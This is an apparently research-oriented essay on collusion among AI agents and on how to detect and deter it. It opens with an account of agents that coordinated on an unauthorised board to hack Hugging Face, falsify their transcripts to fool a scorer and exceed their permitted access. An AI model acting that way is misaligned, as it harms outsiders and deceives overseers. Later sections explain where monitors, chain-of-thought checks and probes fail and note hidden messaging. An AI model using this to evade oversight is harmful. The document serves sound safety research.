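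If collusion has to be secret, it is unclear whether the agents on the message board colluded. OpenAI had not authorised the board, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. The clearest examples were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious uploads. The agents put far more effort into deceiving machines. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, all apparently small tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the purpose was always to fool the scorer. This hardly counts as collusion under a definition that requires hiding from humans. But people who oversee thousands of agents have to rely on automated checks, so it seems better to treat an attempt to deceive a check as an attempt to deceive them.

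There is much less doubt that the agents agreed to work together. They accepted assignments, asked for consent and held each other to their promises in writing. Some found a useful job and started on it, but they also knew they were joining a common project.

The definition by Foxabbott and colleagues is harder to satisfy, because every colluder has to gain while the victims lose. Hugging Face clearly lost. If we measure gains by test scores, the agents gained nothing from the attack, and those that wrecked their own runs may have lost. So the attack isn't even weakly collusive if the baseline is agents that shared a message board but left Hugging Face alone. If the baseline is complete isolation, agents that submitted a code learned from the board would have gained, and a group of them could meet the weak definition. But they would have gained from sharing answers, not from the attack that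 harmed Hugging Face.

The strong version also requires an equilibrium, but an agent that still had a chance of passing could have done better by refusing to sacrifice its run. Sacrifice might have been the best choice for agents that valued their peers' success, but we would be inferring that preference from the behaviour we want to explain.

The agents communicated and took harmful actions, as the definition by Rose and colleagues requires. The board probably caused many of those actions, since agents used credentials and methods that others had posted there. The definition also requires that the action benefit each member, judged by the goal that member was given. The attack was meant to help the agents pass, but it did not. It therefore counts as collusion if trying to advance the goal is enough, but not if the benefit has to be real. It would be odd to clear the agents of collusion because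 they had misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test.

Definitions based on rules or roles cover the attack more easily, because the instructions allowed each agent to use only the specified flaw and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Versions that also require the participants to gain an advantage have the same problem as before. The broadest definition, unwanted cooperation, clearly applies.

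What the outsider was entitled to is unusually easy to identify in this case. Hugging Face had a right not to be hacked, and we can know that without working out a competitive price. An agent acting alone would have wronged it just as much by breaking in, though it might not have managed to.

### Why so many agents joined

One explanation is that the models had learned in training to help other agents. OpenAI trains its models to delegate subtasks and exchange information through an official tool. According to OpenAI's technical report, some agents also found unauthorised ways to communicate during training, which then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that training the models in teamwork led to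 the unauthorised communication.

A habit of helping would explain why the agents helped one another without getting anything in return. In the repeated games of the first section, agents hold back because they expect a reward or fear punishment. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades on the board and no sign of free-riding. The habit could also explain why agents deferred to each other. One agent had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but changed its mind when another agent posted "GO". Still, far more of the agents that joined wanted information about the scorer than mentioned helping peers, so helpfulness is probably a better explanation of how the group worked together than of why it chose this target.

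The difficulty of the test is another possible explanation. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. An agent that cannot succeed honestly and does not give up has a strong reason to look for ways to cheat. Difficulty could also explain some of the sacrifices, because an agent that expects to fail loses little by volunteering. But it does not explain why a failing agent would spend its remaining effort on other agents' tasks.

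The agents' shared training may also matter because nearly all of them ran on one model, so if one copy concluded that the attack was a good idea, the others were likely to agree. Their apparent loyalty to the group could partly be many copies making the same mistake. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested also cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them. The research model had been in training while agents were using an earlier message board, so it may have learned to look for message boards.

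Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. This makes it less likely that the behaviour was peculiar to one OpenAI model. But Anderson notes that Anthropic, too, probably trains its agents to work with subagents, so we cannot yet tell from this case whether such training is the cause.

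He also points out that agents were unlikely to find the OpenAI board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% that joined the attack were therefore not typical of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and an agent doing honest work might have reacted differently to the same messages.

These explanations are compatible, and the incident probably needed more than one of them. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, and a habit of helping may have turned separate attempts into a joint project. Experiments could estimate how much each contributed, ideally with agents assigned to a board at random, so that the cheaters do not select themselves:

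- To test the role of the task, researchers could let agents earn credit by reporting that a task is impossible. If the agents then stopped cheating and attacking outsiders, the badly specified task would be the main cause.
- To test helpfulness, they could give agents solvable tasks and ask them to sacrifice a good chance of success for a peer. OpenAI could also compare versions of a model from before and after its training in teamwork.
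- To test shared training, they could mix models from different companies and vary what each agent is told about its peers. If agents helped supposed copies much more than others, similarity would matter in itself. If they behaved alike whatever they were told, common habits would be more likely.

In a related test, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software setup that its customers' agents use. So the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but the test changed too many things at once to identify the cause. The research model is also hard to study now because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access, and Wijk and colleagues were never able to question it.

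None of these tests would show whether the agents gave any weight to Hugging Face's losses. To find out, researchers would need to run each test twice, once where helping a peer harms an outsider and once where the same help harms no one. Agents that helped equally often in both versions would be ignoring the outsider. If they helped less when it harmed the outsider, they would be showing some concern that developers could try to strengthen.

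## Tests from outcomes, messages and internal activity

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack began after the damage, when the victim was already known. A company that runs agents every day needs tests that work sooner, even when nobody has complained. It can examine what the agents achieved, change their circumstances and watch how they respond, read what they write, or measure activity inside the models. Most of these tests can detect that agents are acting together, but they can distinguish beneficial cooperation from collusion only if the tester has already decided whose losses count.

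### Shortfall from a known best result

*Colosseum* gives a team of language-model agents joint tasks for which the researchers know the best possible team score. The agents divide up software tickets as engineers, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospitals. The team's shortfall from the joint optimum is the best possible score minus its actual score.

A separate measure, the coalition's advantage, shows who lost out. It is the average hindsight regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside. An agent's hindsight regret is how much more it would have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same.

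For example, suppose agents A, B and C each pick one of four tickets, and if two agents pick the same ticket, neither earns anything. A and B form a coalition. The table shows what each agent would earn from each ticket.

| | Bug fix | Tests | Manual | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best division gives the bug fix to C, the tests to B and the manual to A, for a total of 15. Instead, A takes the bug fix, B takes the tests, and they falsely tell C that someone is already writing the manual, so C takes the review. The team earns 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, which is 4 less than the best division. C could have earned 2 by writing the manual, so its regret is 1. A and B could not have done better, so their regret is 0 and the coalition's advantage is 1.

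If A and B had taken the same tickets without lying, C would have written the manual. The shortfall would still have been 3, but the coalition's advantage would have been 0, because C would have chosen the best remaining ticket. In this example the advantage detects the lie, which left C worse off by 1, but not the loss of the bug fix, which left C worse off by 6.

The shortfall also fails to reveal some collusion. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to favour themselves while leaving the team's score intact. When the coalition included the agent that controlled supplies, the team's shortfall stayed at its normal level, although the coalition usually came out ahead of the other agents. An auditor therefore needs to measure both the team's shortfall and the coalition's advantage over the other agents.

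Even honest language models may not find the best division, so *Colosseum* also uses runs without a private channel as a baseline for otherwise identical runs in which two agents have one.

### When the judge and the scores disagree

In the main experiment, the researchers opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents without hinting that the agents should use it against anyone. They tested 19 models, with ten matched pairs of runs for each. A language model also rated the agents' messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

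The private channel raised the judge's rating of how collusive the agents' messages looked by 0.51 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It did not reliably make their actions more collusive. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on who gained.

Individual models could show the opposite pattern, in which the coalition's advantage rises but the judge's rating barely changes. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce, while the judge's rating rose by a full point in only two. The researchers then ran 50 pairs with GPT-4.1 mini, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30, while the judge's rating rose by only 0.13. They had picked this model because its advantage looked high in the smaller test, so somebody should repeat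 the larger test before relying on the result.

On 36 transcripts, the judge agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual rater did. But a rating of 2 on its scale means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a half-point rise may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. *Colosseum* gives one message as an example of uninstructed collusion that most managers would see as good teamwork: an agent claims a job that suits its skills, suggests a cheaper one for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. Writing style may also affect the ratings, since they rose more for wordy models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for the terse Gemini 2.5 Flash.

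*Colosseum* also depends on conditions that few real systems meet. The auditor has to know which agents belong to the coalition, and the agents make their decisions in a single step, so there are no delayed effects to trace.

### Audits by hindsight regret

Competing sellers have no joint task, so a regulator can't measure how far they fall short on one. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing each seller separately. A competitive seller earns roughly as much as it can given what the others are doing, so one that keeps passing up easy profits may be colluding.

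Let *p*ₜ be the price that a seller charged in round *t*, *x*ₜ(*p*) the amount it would have sold at price *p*, and *c* its cost per unit. Let σ be a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "whenever you charged 0.66, charge 0.60". Over *T* rounds, the seller's hindsight regret is the highest value, over all such rules, of

(1/*T*) Σₜ [(σ(*p*ₜ) − *c*)·*x*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − (*p*ₜ − *c*)·*x*ₜ(*p*ₜ)].

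A seller passes the test if its swap regret, described in the section on pricing algorithms, is close to zero for at least one cost that the regulator considers possible.

In Hartline and colleagues' numerical example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and the collusive prices are about 0.60 and 0.66. When the second seller charges 0.66, the first seller's chance of a sale at any price *p* up to 0.66 is about 0.942 − *p*. At 0.60, the first seller has a margin of 0.50 and a 0.342 chance of a sale, so it earns about 0.171 a round on average. Its best price would be about 0.52, which would earn about 0.177. Its regret, the profit it loses by not charging that price, is only about 0.006 a round, less than 4% of its profit, so an auditor needs a lot of data to detect it.

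The replacement rules matter because a weaker measure, which compares the seller's earnings only with what the best single price would have earned, misses some collusion. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so the weaker measure finds nothing wrong. The full measure detects that the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

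*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the weaker measure also fails when neither seller has private information, because one seller can steer a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that two standard algorithms satisfying the weaker measure settled at the competitive price in simulations. However, algorithms can satisfy that measure even when prices are arbitrarily high.

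Auditors can't observe how much a seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The 2024 audit therefore required sellers to have some chance of charging every price in every round. Real sellers may refuse, for example because they prefer 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 version lets a seller avoid some prices and uses the highest regret that fits the data.

### What a pass certifies

A pass means that, during the period audited, the seller's prices were close to the best ones for itself at some plausible cost. It doesn't certify the algorithm, which might behave differently against other rivals, or establish the seller's true cost. In the example above, 0.60 would be the first seller's best price if its cost were about 0.26 instead of 0.10, so a regulator who couldn't rule out 0.26 would have to pass it. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning sellers that had reached high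 prices. These sellers failed the audit when the regulator knew their costs fairly precisely and passed when the regulator allowed for much higher costs.

One seller passing the audit is weak evidence that the market price is competitive. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, the seller that learned to charge nearly the monopoly price would pass. Its rival, which drew prices at random, would fail because it could have earned far more by always undercutting slightly. So the audit detects a case that the forced price cut misses.

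Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion either. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the audit flags sellers whose software makes statistical mistakes as well as those that have learned strategies like tit-for-tat. Hartline and colleagues accept this, arguing that good algorithms are available and regulators can reasonably require them. The audit may also miss some coordination. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes bidders who coordinate through a shared random signal and show no more regret than competitive bidders with the same spread of bids.

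The bay and market examples show what these outcome measures detect. In the table, the only candidates for the best joint result are the two outcomes from the first section, where both agents hold back or both go all out.

| Conduct | Shortfall, counting only the agents | Shortfall, counting outsiders too | Hindsight regret of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleets hold back | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fleets go all out | 4 | 8 | 0 |
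| Shops keep prices high | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Shops undercut | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each fleet that holds back earns 4 when it could have earned 6, so it fails the regret audit, just as a shop in a cartel does. Two fleets that empty the bay both pass the audit. Counting only the agents' earnings in the shortfall leads to the opposite error, because the cartel then scores as perfect teamwork. The column that includes outsiders classifies both cases correctly, but only because someone has already measured what the town and the consumers gain.

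This isn't a problem for Hartline's audit in retail markets, the setting he and his colleagues designed it for. Buyers there are entitled to sellers who act independently, and the audit tests for something close to that. A regulator would have no reason to use it on a fishery.

### Removing channels and changing partners

Outcomes alone often don't show why agents behaved as they did. A tester who controls the system can change one condition and compare the result with an unchanged run.

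Removing a communication channel shows whether the agents relied on it. Anthropic's pricing agents kept matching each other's prices through a public board after losing their private channel, so private messages can't fully explain the matching. *Colosseum* instead adds a private channel. It acknowledges in its limitations section that this gives agents both secrecy and more room to talk, and that the experiment can't fully separate the two. Adding a public channel of the same size as a comparison would help.

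Changing partners shows whether an arrangement depends on a particular relationship, as the high prices in *Sticky Collusion* seem to have done.

Cutting a communication link or replacing an agent does not reveal whether the agents' arrangement is harmful. If fishing fleets use a radio link to agree on small catches, cutting the link or replacing one of the captains may well lead to overfishing. In both cases, the tester would learn that the agents had been coordinating and what their coordination depended on.

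### Changing only what happens to outsiders

A better test would keep the agents' situation the same and change only the effect on everyone else. The bay and market stories nearly do this, because the agents earn the same in both. But language models also respond to words such as "fish" and "price", so the test should use a single neutral story instead.

For example, two agents might decide each month how much of a product their companies supply. Their instructions, earnings, partners and communication channels would be the same in two versions of the test. In one version, a background document would show that low supply raises local residents' gain from 1 to 5. In the other, it would show that low supply cuts their gain from 10 to 3. The researchers would compare how often the agents kept supply low in each version. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the results.

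| Agent | Holds back when this helps residents | Holds back when this hurts them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 95% | 95% | Cooperates with its partner and ignores residents |
| L | 5% | 5% | Competes and ignores residents |
| M | 95% | 5% | Takes residents' gains into account |

Both the helpful and harmful versions are needed to identify M as the agent most people would want in each. A cooperation benchmark that used only the helpful version would give K and M the same score, and a collusion benchmark that used only the harmful version would do the same for L and M.

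This test comes closest to showing what separates beneficial cooperation from collusion, because temptation, the threat of punishment and the skills required are the same in both versions. If behaviour changes, the cause is either the residents' stake or chance. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Anthropic's search for software flaws and its pricing game differed in their goals, payoffs and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect on outsiders.

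In this test, a language model might respond to the people described in the document because the document draws attention to them, and then overlook people affected by its everyday work whom nobody has described to it. Researchers could make the test more realistic by placing the information in a long report that the agent has to consult for other reasons.

Outsiders can also lose something without being wronged, as the fish wholesaler example showed, so the researchers should add a version in which outsiders lose something they have no right to, such as the weak competition a rival hoped for. They would have to decide beforehand which losses belong in that version, and people may disagree with their choice.

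### Whether agents would disclose an arrangement

Another possible test is whether agents would tell the people affected what they have agreed to do. The fleets could tell the town that they have limited their catches, and the town would probably be glad. Shops that told customers about an agreement to keep prices high could expect complaints and perhaps an investigation by the competition authority.

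A tester could pause a run and ask each agent to write an accurate notice to everyone affected by the agents' arrangement. The tester could also announce that private messages will be made public, then compare the agents' conduct with that in an otherwise identical run where the messages stay private. The tester would check whether the notices are truthful, whether the agents keep to the arrangement when their messages are made public, and whether the affected people object once they understand it.

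The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in *Colosseum* on agents instructed to work for their coalition. A monitor read their private channel and posted a report on the public board when it found them coordinating. Across 40 matched pairs of runs, the coalition's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The advantage had evidently depended largely on secrecy, or on the agents' expectation of it.

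But the monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not it affected other agents. It would have flagged two honest agents that privately agreed to avoid duplicating work. The experiment therefore shows that exposure can disrupt private coordination, but not that it disrupts only the harmful kind.

Agents' willingness to disclose their cooperation, like secrecy, is an imperfect sign of whether it is beneficial. Buyers preparing a joint bid, for example, may have good reasons to keep it confidential until the auction. How the affected people respond is more informative, though they may object to legitimate cooperation too, as employers would to many lawful unions.

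### Honest reasoning and collusive prices

A model's chain of thought might expose an arrangement that agents never discuss with each other. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, September 2026) studied nine models and examined whether those that reached collusive prices also gave misleading accounts of their reasoning.

They put the models in the same kind of market as Calvano and colleagues, with two sellers running on the same model for 300 rounds. They repeated the experiment with three sellers for eight of the models. They then measured honesty in two ways. "Matching causes" compares the causes a model named in its reasoning, such as the rival's price, with statistical estimates of what its behaviour actually depended on. A score of 1 means full agreement. The "intent gap" compares how often the reasoning sounded cooperative, competitive or neutral with how often the prices did. A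 score of 0 means full agreement. The table shows both measures for the two-seller market.

| Model | Profit index, two sellers | Profit index, three sellers | Matching causes | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
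| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | Not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The three proprietary models earned more than competitive profits in both markets, as did Mistral 7B by a small margin. The other five undercut each other so heavily that they earned less than competing sellers should. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model, and its stated intentions matched its prices closely. GPT-5 described the causes of its behaviour most accurately and also charged high prices. An overseer who treated dishonest reasoning as a sign of collusion would have had most reason to suspect models that made very little profit.

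Lee and Park probably overstate the two-seller profits. They give the competitive and monopoly profits as 0.183 and 0.316, but the demand formula gives about 0.223 and 0.337. If their index uses the lower figures, correcting it reduces Sonnet's score to about 0.79, GPT-5's to 0.30 and Haiku's to 0.08, and makes Mistral's negative. The three-seller benchmarks are about right, but those results come from only six runs per model and vary a lot. The main finding still holds for Sonnet and GPT-5, but the evidence that Haiku and Mistral colluded is weak.

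Lee and Park conclude that monitoring chains of thought can't be a standalone safeguard. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that checking whether reasoning is honest doesn't reveal whether prices are collusive. They didn't measure how often a monitor that simply read the reasoning would have recognised collusion, and they say a regulator could identify coordination from the Claude models' reasoning if it knew to look there.

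Their measure of intent is also coarse. A price counts as cooperative if it is above the rival's previous price and competitive if it is below. Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price for 200 rounds would count as neutral, although this conduct should worry a regulator most.

Even an honest chain of thought, like the agents' messages, may read the same in the bay and in the market. The chain of thought helps most when an agent mentions effects on outsiders, such as customers paying more. Agents may also never write down what matters, or may hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so an innocent-looking transcript doesn't prove that they acted independently.

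### Combining probes across agents

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. Rose and colleagues trained theirs on committees of four agents that discussed a question and then voted. In half of the runs, some agents were instructed to steer the vote towards a poor outcome and could plan this in private beforehand. In the other half, no agent had such instructions or a private channel.

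The probe scores each agent on how closely its internal activity resembles that of a colluder. Since collusion involves a group, the researchers must combine these scores. Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0. One method takes the highest score, 2.1. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, giving 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. The second method works well when exactly two of the four collude. If all four collude and each scores 2.0, the difference is 0, even though the highest score is 2.0.

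A third method ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activity patterns are. The other two train further classifiers, one on several features of the scores and one on the agents' activity patterns, ordered by suspicion. No method was best in every case. Rose and colleagues had expected this, because the best method depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows, which an overseer doesn't know in advance.

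They report their results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. One test task, absent from the training data, was a blackjack game in which one agent secretly counted cards for a partner. On this task, the best method for each of four open models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 collusive games, even when given some examples.

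The probes did much worse on collusion that arose without instructions. In one environment, two agents had to approve or reject each other's work. A software fault prevented them from sending enough information to check it, but they sometimes approved it anyway. The five methods scored 0.73, 0.64, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so three were no better than guessing.

Rose and colleagues counted 229 of the 480 rounds in that environment as collusive, but another language model found collusive reasoning in the agents' written explanations in only 2. This could mean that collusion usually leaves no trace in text, or that many of the 229 rounds weren't collusion. The researchers say they don't know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just used poor judgement. They also counted rounds in which only one agent colluded, although their own definition of collusion requires at least two.

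### The judgement in the labels

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the runs that its trainers labelled collusive from the rest. In the committee task, only the colluders had harmful instructions, a private conversation and something to conceal, so a high score could reflect any of the three. A probe that mainly detects private planning would also flag agents that plan privately for harmless reasons, such as organising a surprise party.

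By choosing the labels, the trainers have therefore already decided who was wronged. Under the definition used by Rose and colleagues, the platform's operator makes that choice. The operator could label small catches as harmful and train a probe to recognise conservation agreements, possibly with an excellent AUROC.

A more informative training set would include agents that plan together as secretly and closely as the colluders do, but for the benefit of outsiders. If a probe could still separate the two groups in unfamiliar tasks, it might be detecting something about the agents' regard for the people affected. If its score fell to 0.5, it had been detecting only private coordination.

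### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose an operator tests 10,000 interactions, of which 100 are collusive. If the test catches 95% of the collusive cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will produce 95 correct flags and 495 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not collusive | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
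| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged cases (16%) are collusive. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1%. Whether 495 false alarms are tolerable depends on how the operator responds to a flag, since reading a log is much less disruptive than closing a market.

An AUROC close to 1 doesn't solve this, because it measures how well the test ranks cases, not how it performs at a particular threshold. On harder tasks, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method that Rose and colleagues tested caught only 38% of collusive runs with false alarms limited to 1%. In the example above, that would mean 38 correct flags, 99 false ones and 62 missed cases.

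On the blackjack task, one method separated the runs perfectly, but there were only 20 honest games. A test that wrongly flags 14% of honest games on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 20. Agents may also change their behaviour when they know they are being monitored. Rose and colleagues cite a study by Das and colleagues in which probes still ranked such agents well but could catch far fewer of them at a fixed threshold.

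Combining tests can help if they make different mistakes. If a second test had the same accuracy as the first and its errors were independent, both tests would flag about 90 of the 100 collusive cases and 25 of the others, so 78% of the cases flagged by both would be collusive. Accumulating evidence over many rounds works in a similar way. Rose and colleagues describe a way to do this that keeps the overall false-alarm rate below a chosen limit, but they haven't yet tested it at scale.

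Tests are unlikely to make independent errors when innocent agents also cooperate. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,900 innocent cases involve agents that coordinate closely for good reasons, and the test detects coordination rather than collusion. It might flag 95% of those cases, or 1,900, as well as 5% of the other 7,900, or 395. Then only 95 of 2,390 flags, about 4%, would be correct. A second test that also responds to coordination would flag most of the same 1,900 cases again. A false-alarm rate measured only on agents working separately is therefore weak evidence of the rate for agents that are supposed to work together.

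## Rules and designs that leave room for useful cooperation

An operator that can't reliably tell collusion from useful teamwork can still try to make collusion unprofitable. In the market example, each shop gains 2 a round by keeping prices high. Suppose an overseer catches a colluding shop with probability *p* in each round and imposes a penalty *S*, and never penalises agents that act separately. Keeping prices high is no longer profitable once the expected penalty, *pS*, reaches 2. But each fleet in the bay also gains 2 a round by limiting its catch. If the overseer wrongly penalises a fleet with probability *f*, the fleets will keep protecting the fish only while *fS* is below 2.

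The penalty therefore has to be at least 2/*p* and less than 2/*f*. If *p* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.05, any penalty of at least 4 and less than 40 works. If the overseer reacts to any coordination, *p* and *f* are equal, and a penalty large enough to break the cartel will also lead the fleets to overfish.

We need to know how much collusion a rule or design prevents and how much useful cooperation it blocks. The market experiments below measured only the effect on collusion.

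### A written ban and an enforced one

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that each decide how much to make of two products. Prices fall as total output rises. Without rules, such agents often divide the market, each taking over one product, so buyers of either product face a near-monopoly.

The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in same-model and in mixed pairs. One condition had no rules. In another, the prompt banned collusion and market division and warned that someone might be monitoring the agents. In the third, a program enforced a "governance graph", a public file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted change from one status to another. It worked as follows:

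1. After each round, a detector applied fixed formulas to the firms' public output. It looked for firms that changed output together, output that stayed unusually similar across firms, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialised.
2. A firm that crossed the thresholds got a warning. If the problem continued, the program took 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, it suspended the firm for several rounds.
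3. Two clean rounds earned a credit that could reduce later fines.
4. Each agent's next prompt gave its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

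The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it (3.60 compared with 2.93). Bans sometimes help, since deleting one increased collusion in eight of the 14 models tested in *More than Independent*. The enforced graph reduced average severity in all six pairings, though it needed frequent punishment to do so. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

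The severity score is based on specialisation and on one firm's dominance of a product, the same two things the program punished. It shows that agents avoided what the detector was designed to flag, but it doesn't measure how much buyers gained. Profits fell by 16%, and the fines may explain part of that. The agents in this condition also received advice every round, including "Diversify across commodities", so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fines.

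That advice could have its own drawback. The sample prompt gives one firm a unit cost of $40 for one product and $50 for the other. If the rival's costs are reversed, as in the earlier study that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, some specialisation lowers production costs. Their score allows for as much specialisation as competing firms would choose, but the experiment gave the agents no opportunity for useful cooperation.

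### Penalties built into profits

An older approach puts the penalty into the learning rule. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, simulated two platforms that each serve buyers and sellers and charge both groups. The platforms used Q-learning, the table-based method from the section on pricing algorithms. The researchers reduced a platform's reward by

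ρ × (its price − the average price of the two platforms)

whenever its price was above the average, with a separate term for each group of users. In two markets where the profit index had been above 0.7, a ρ of about 0.2 or 0.3 brought it down to roughly 0.3. That was the index when users gained nothing from the presence of other users. Still larger penalties could push profits below the competitive level.

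Two platforms that charge the same monopoly price pay no penalty under this rule, because neither is above the average. The rule penalises a platform that tries to lead prices up, but also one that charges more because its service is better or costs more to provide. The equivalent rule in the bay would penalise the fleet with the smaller catch, and so would discourage either fleet from holding back first.

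*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, September 2026) tested measures against collusion between language model agents. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods in Calvano and colleagues' market. Garra used two versions of the prompt, both with the goal of maximizing long-run profit. The cautious version included an instruction not to undermine profitability, while the aggressive one mentioned risky pricing and included the point that lower prices usually sell more. The table gives a price index for the last 50 periods, averaged over seven runs, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

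| Measure | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

For the hidden damages, a program kept a running total of how much each seller had overcharged. It multiplied this total by a probability of detection that rose with the market price, then subtracted the result from the profit the agent saw. The agents didn't know the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed it. The third seller drew its prices at random from around the old competitive price. Garra recalculated the benchmarks for that case because an extra seller lowers the competitive price.

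The hidden damages look better than the warning, but with seven runs per figure, the difference between 0.24 and 0.08 could easily be chance. Under the aggressive prompt, prices were slightly higher after both measures, which may also be chance. The third seller had the largest effect, though Garra acknowledges that part of it is ordinary competition.

A regulator has to know the competitive price to calculate the damages, and that price is often the hardest thing to establish in a real market. The formula would also count against the fleets if small catches raised fish prices, even when the town gained far more than fish buyers lost.

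### Rewards for breaking ranks

Competition authorities often rely on members of a cartel to reveal it. Under a leniency programme, the first firm to confess escapes punishment while the others pay fines. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck cartel, in which the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by reporting it. Because each member has a reason to confess first, the programme can undermine trust even within a cartel that no outsider has noticed.

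Banerjee (2023), in *Combating Algorithmic Collusion*, adapts this idea to pricing software with a "two-stage price drop rule". In the market example it would work like this:

1. The shops charge a high price and earn 4 each. The platform on which they sell announces the rule.
2. Shop A undercuts shop B and earns 6. This is the first price drop.
3. Shop B cuts its own price in response. This second drop would normally reduce A's earnings to 2.
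4. The platform pays A enough to bring its earnings back to 6 for as long as the price war lasts. Limits on A's price and sales stop it from selling a single item and collecting the rest from the platform.

A and B can no longer deter each other from cutting prices by threatening a price war. Only the first to cut gets the protection, so each shop wants to move before the other. In theory, both drop to the competitive price at once. Neither has a reason to cut further, so no second drop occurs and the platform never pays.

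Banerjee tested a simplified version on pairs of Q-learning programs. The average price over 108 simulations fell from 1.69 to 1.59, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. The markup over the competitive price therefore fell by 47% without any payments from the platform, but theory predicted that it would disappear. The simplified rule also requires the platform to know the sellers' costs. When the platform's cost estimate was 25% too high, the markup fell by only 26%.

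When Banerjee introduced the rule, the programs also received further training and new information about earlier price drops. Repeating the test with the same training but no promise of payment would help check whether the promise caused the fall.

Banerjee's rule has one clear advantage over ordinary leniency, because it responds only to prices and does not require a participant to confess. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent can take part in collusion without representing it as collusion, so it may have nothing to report.

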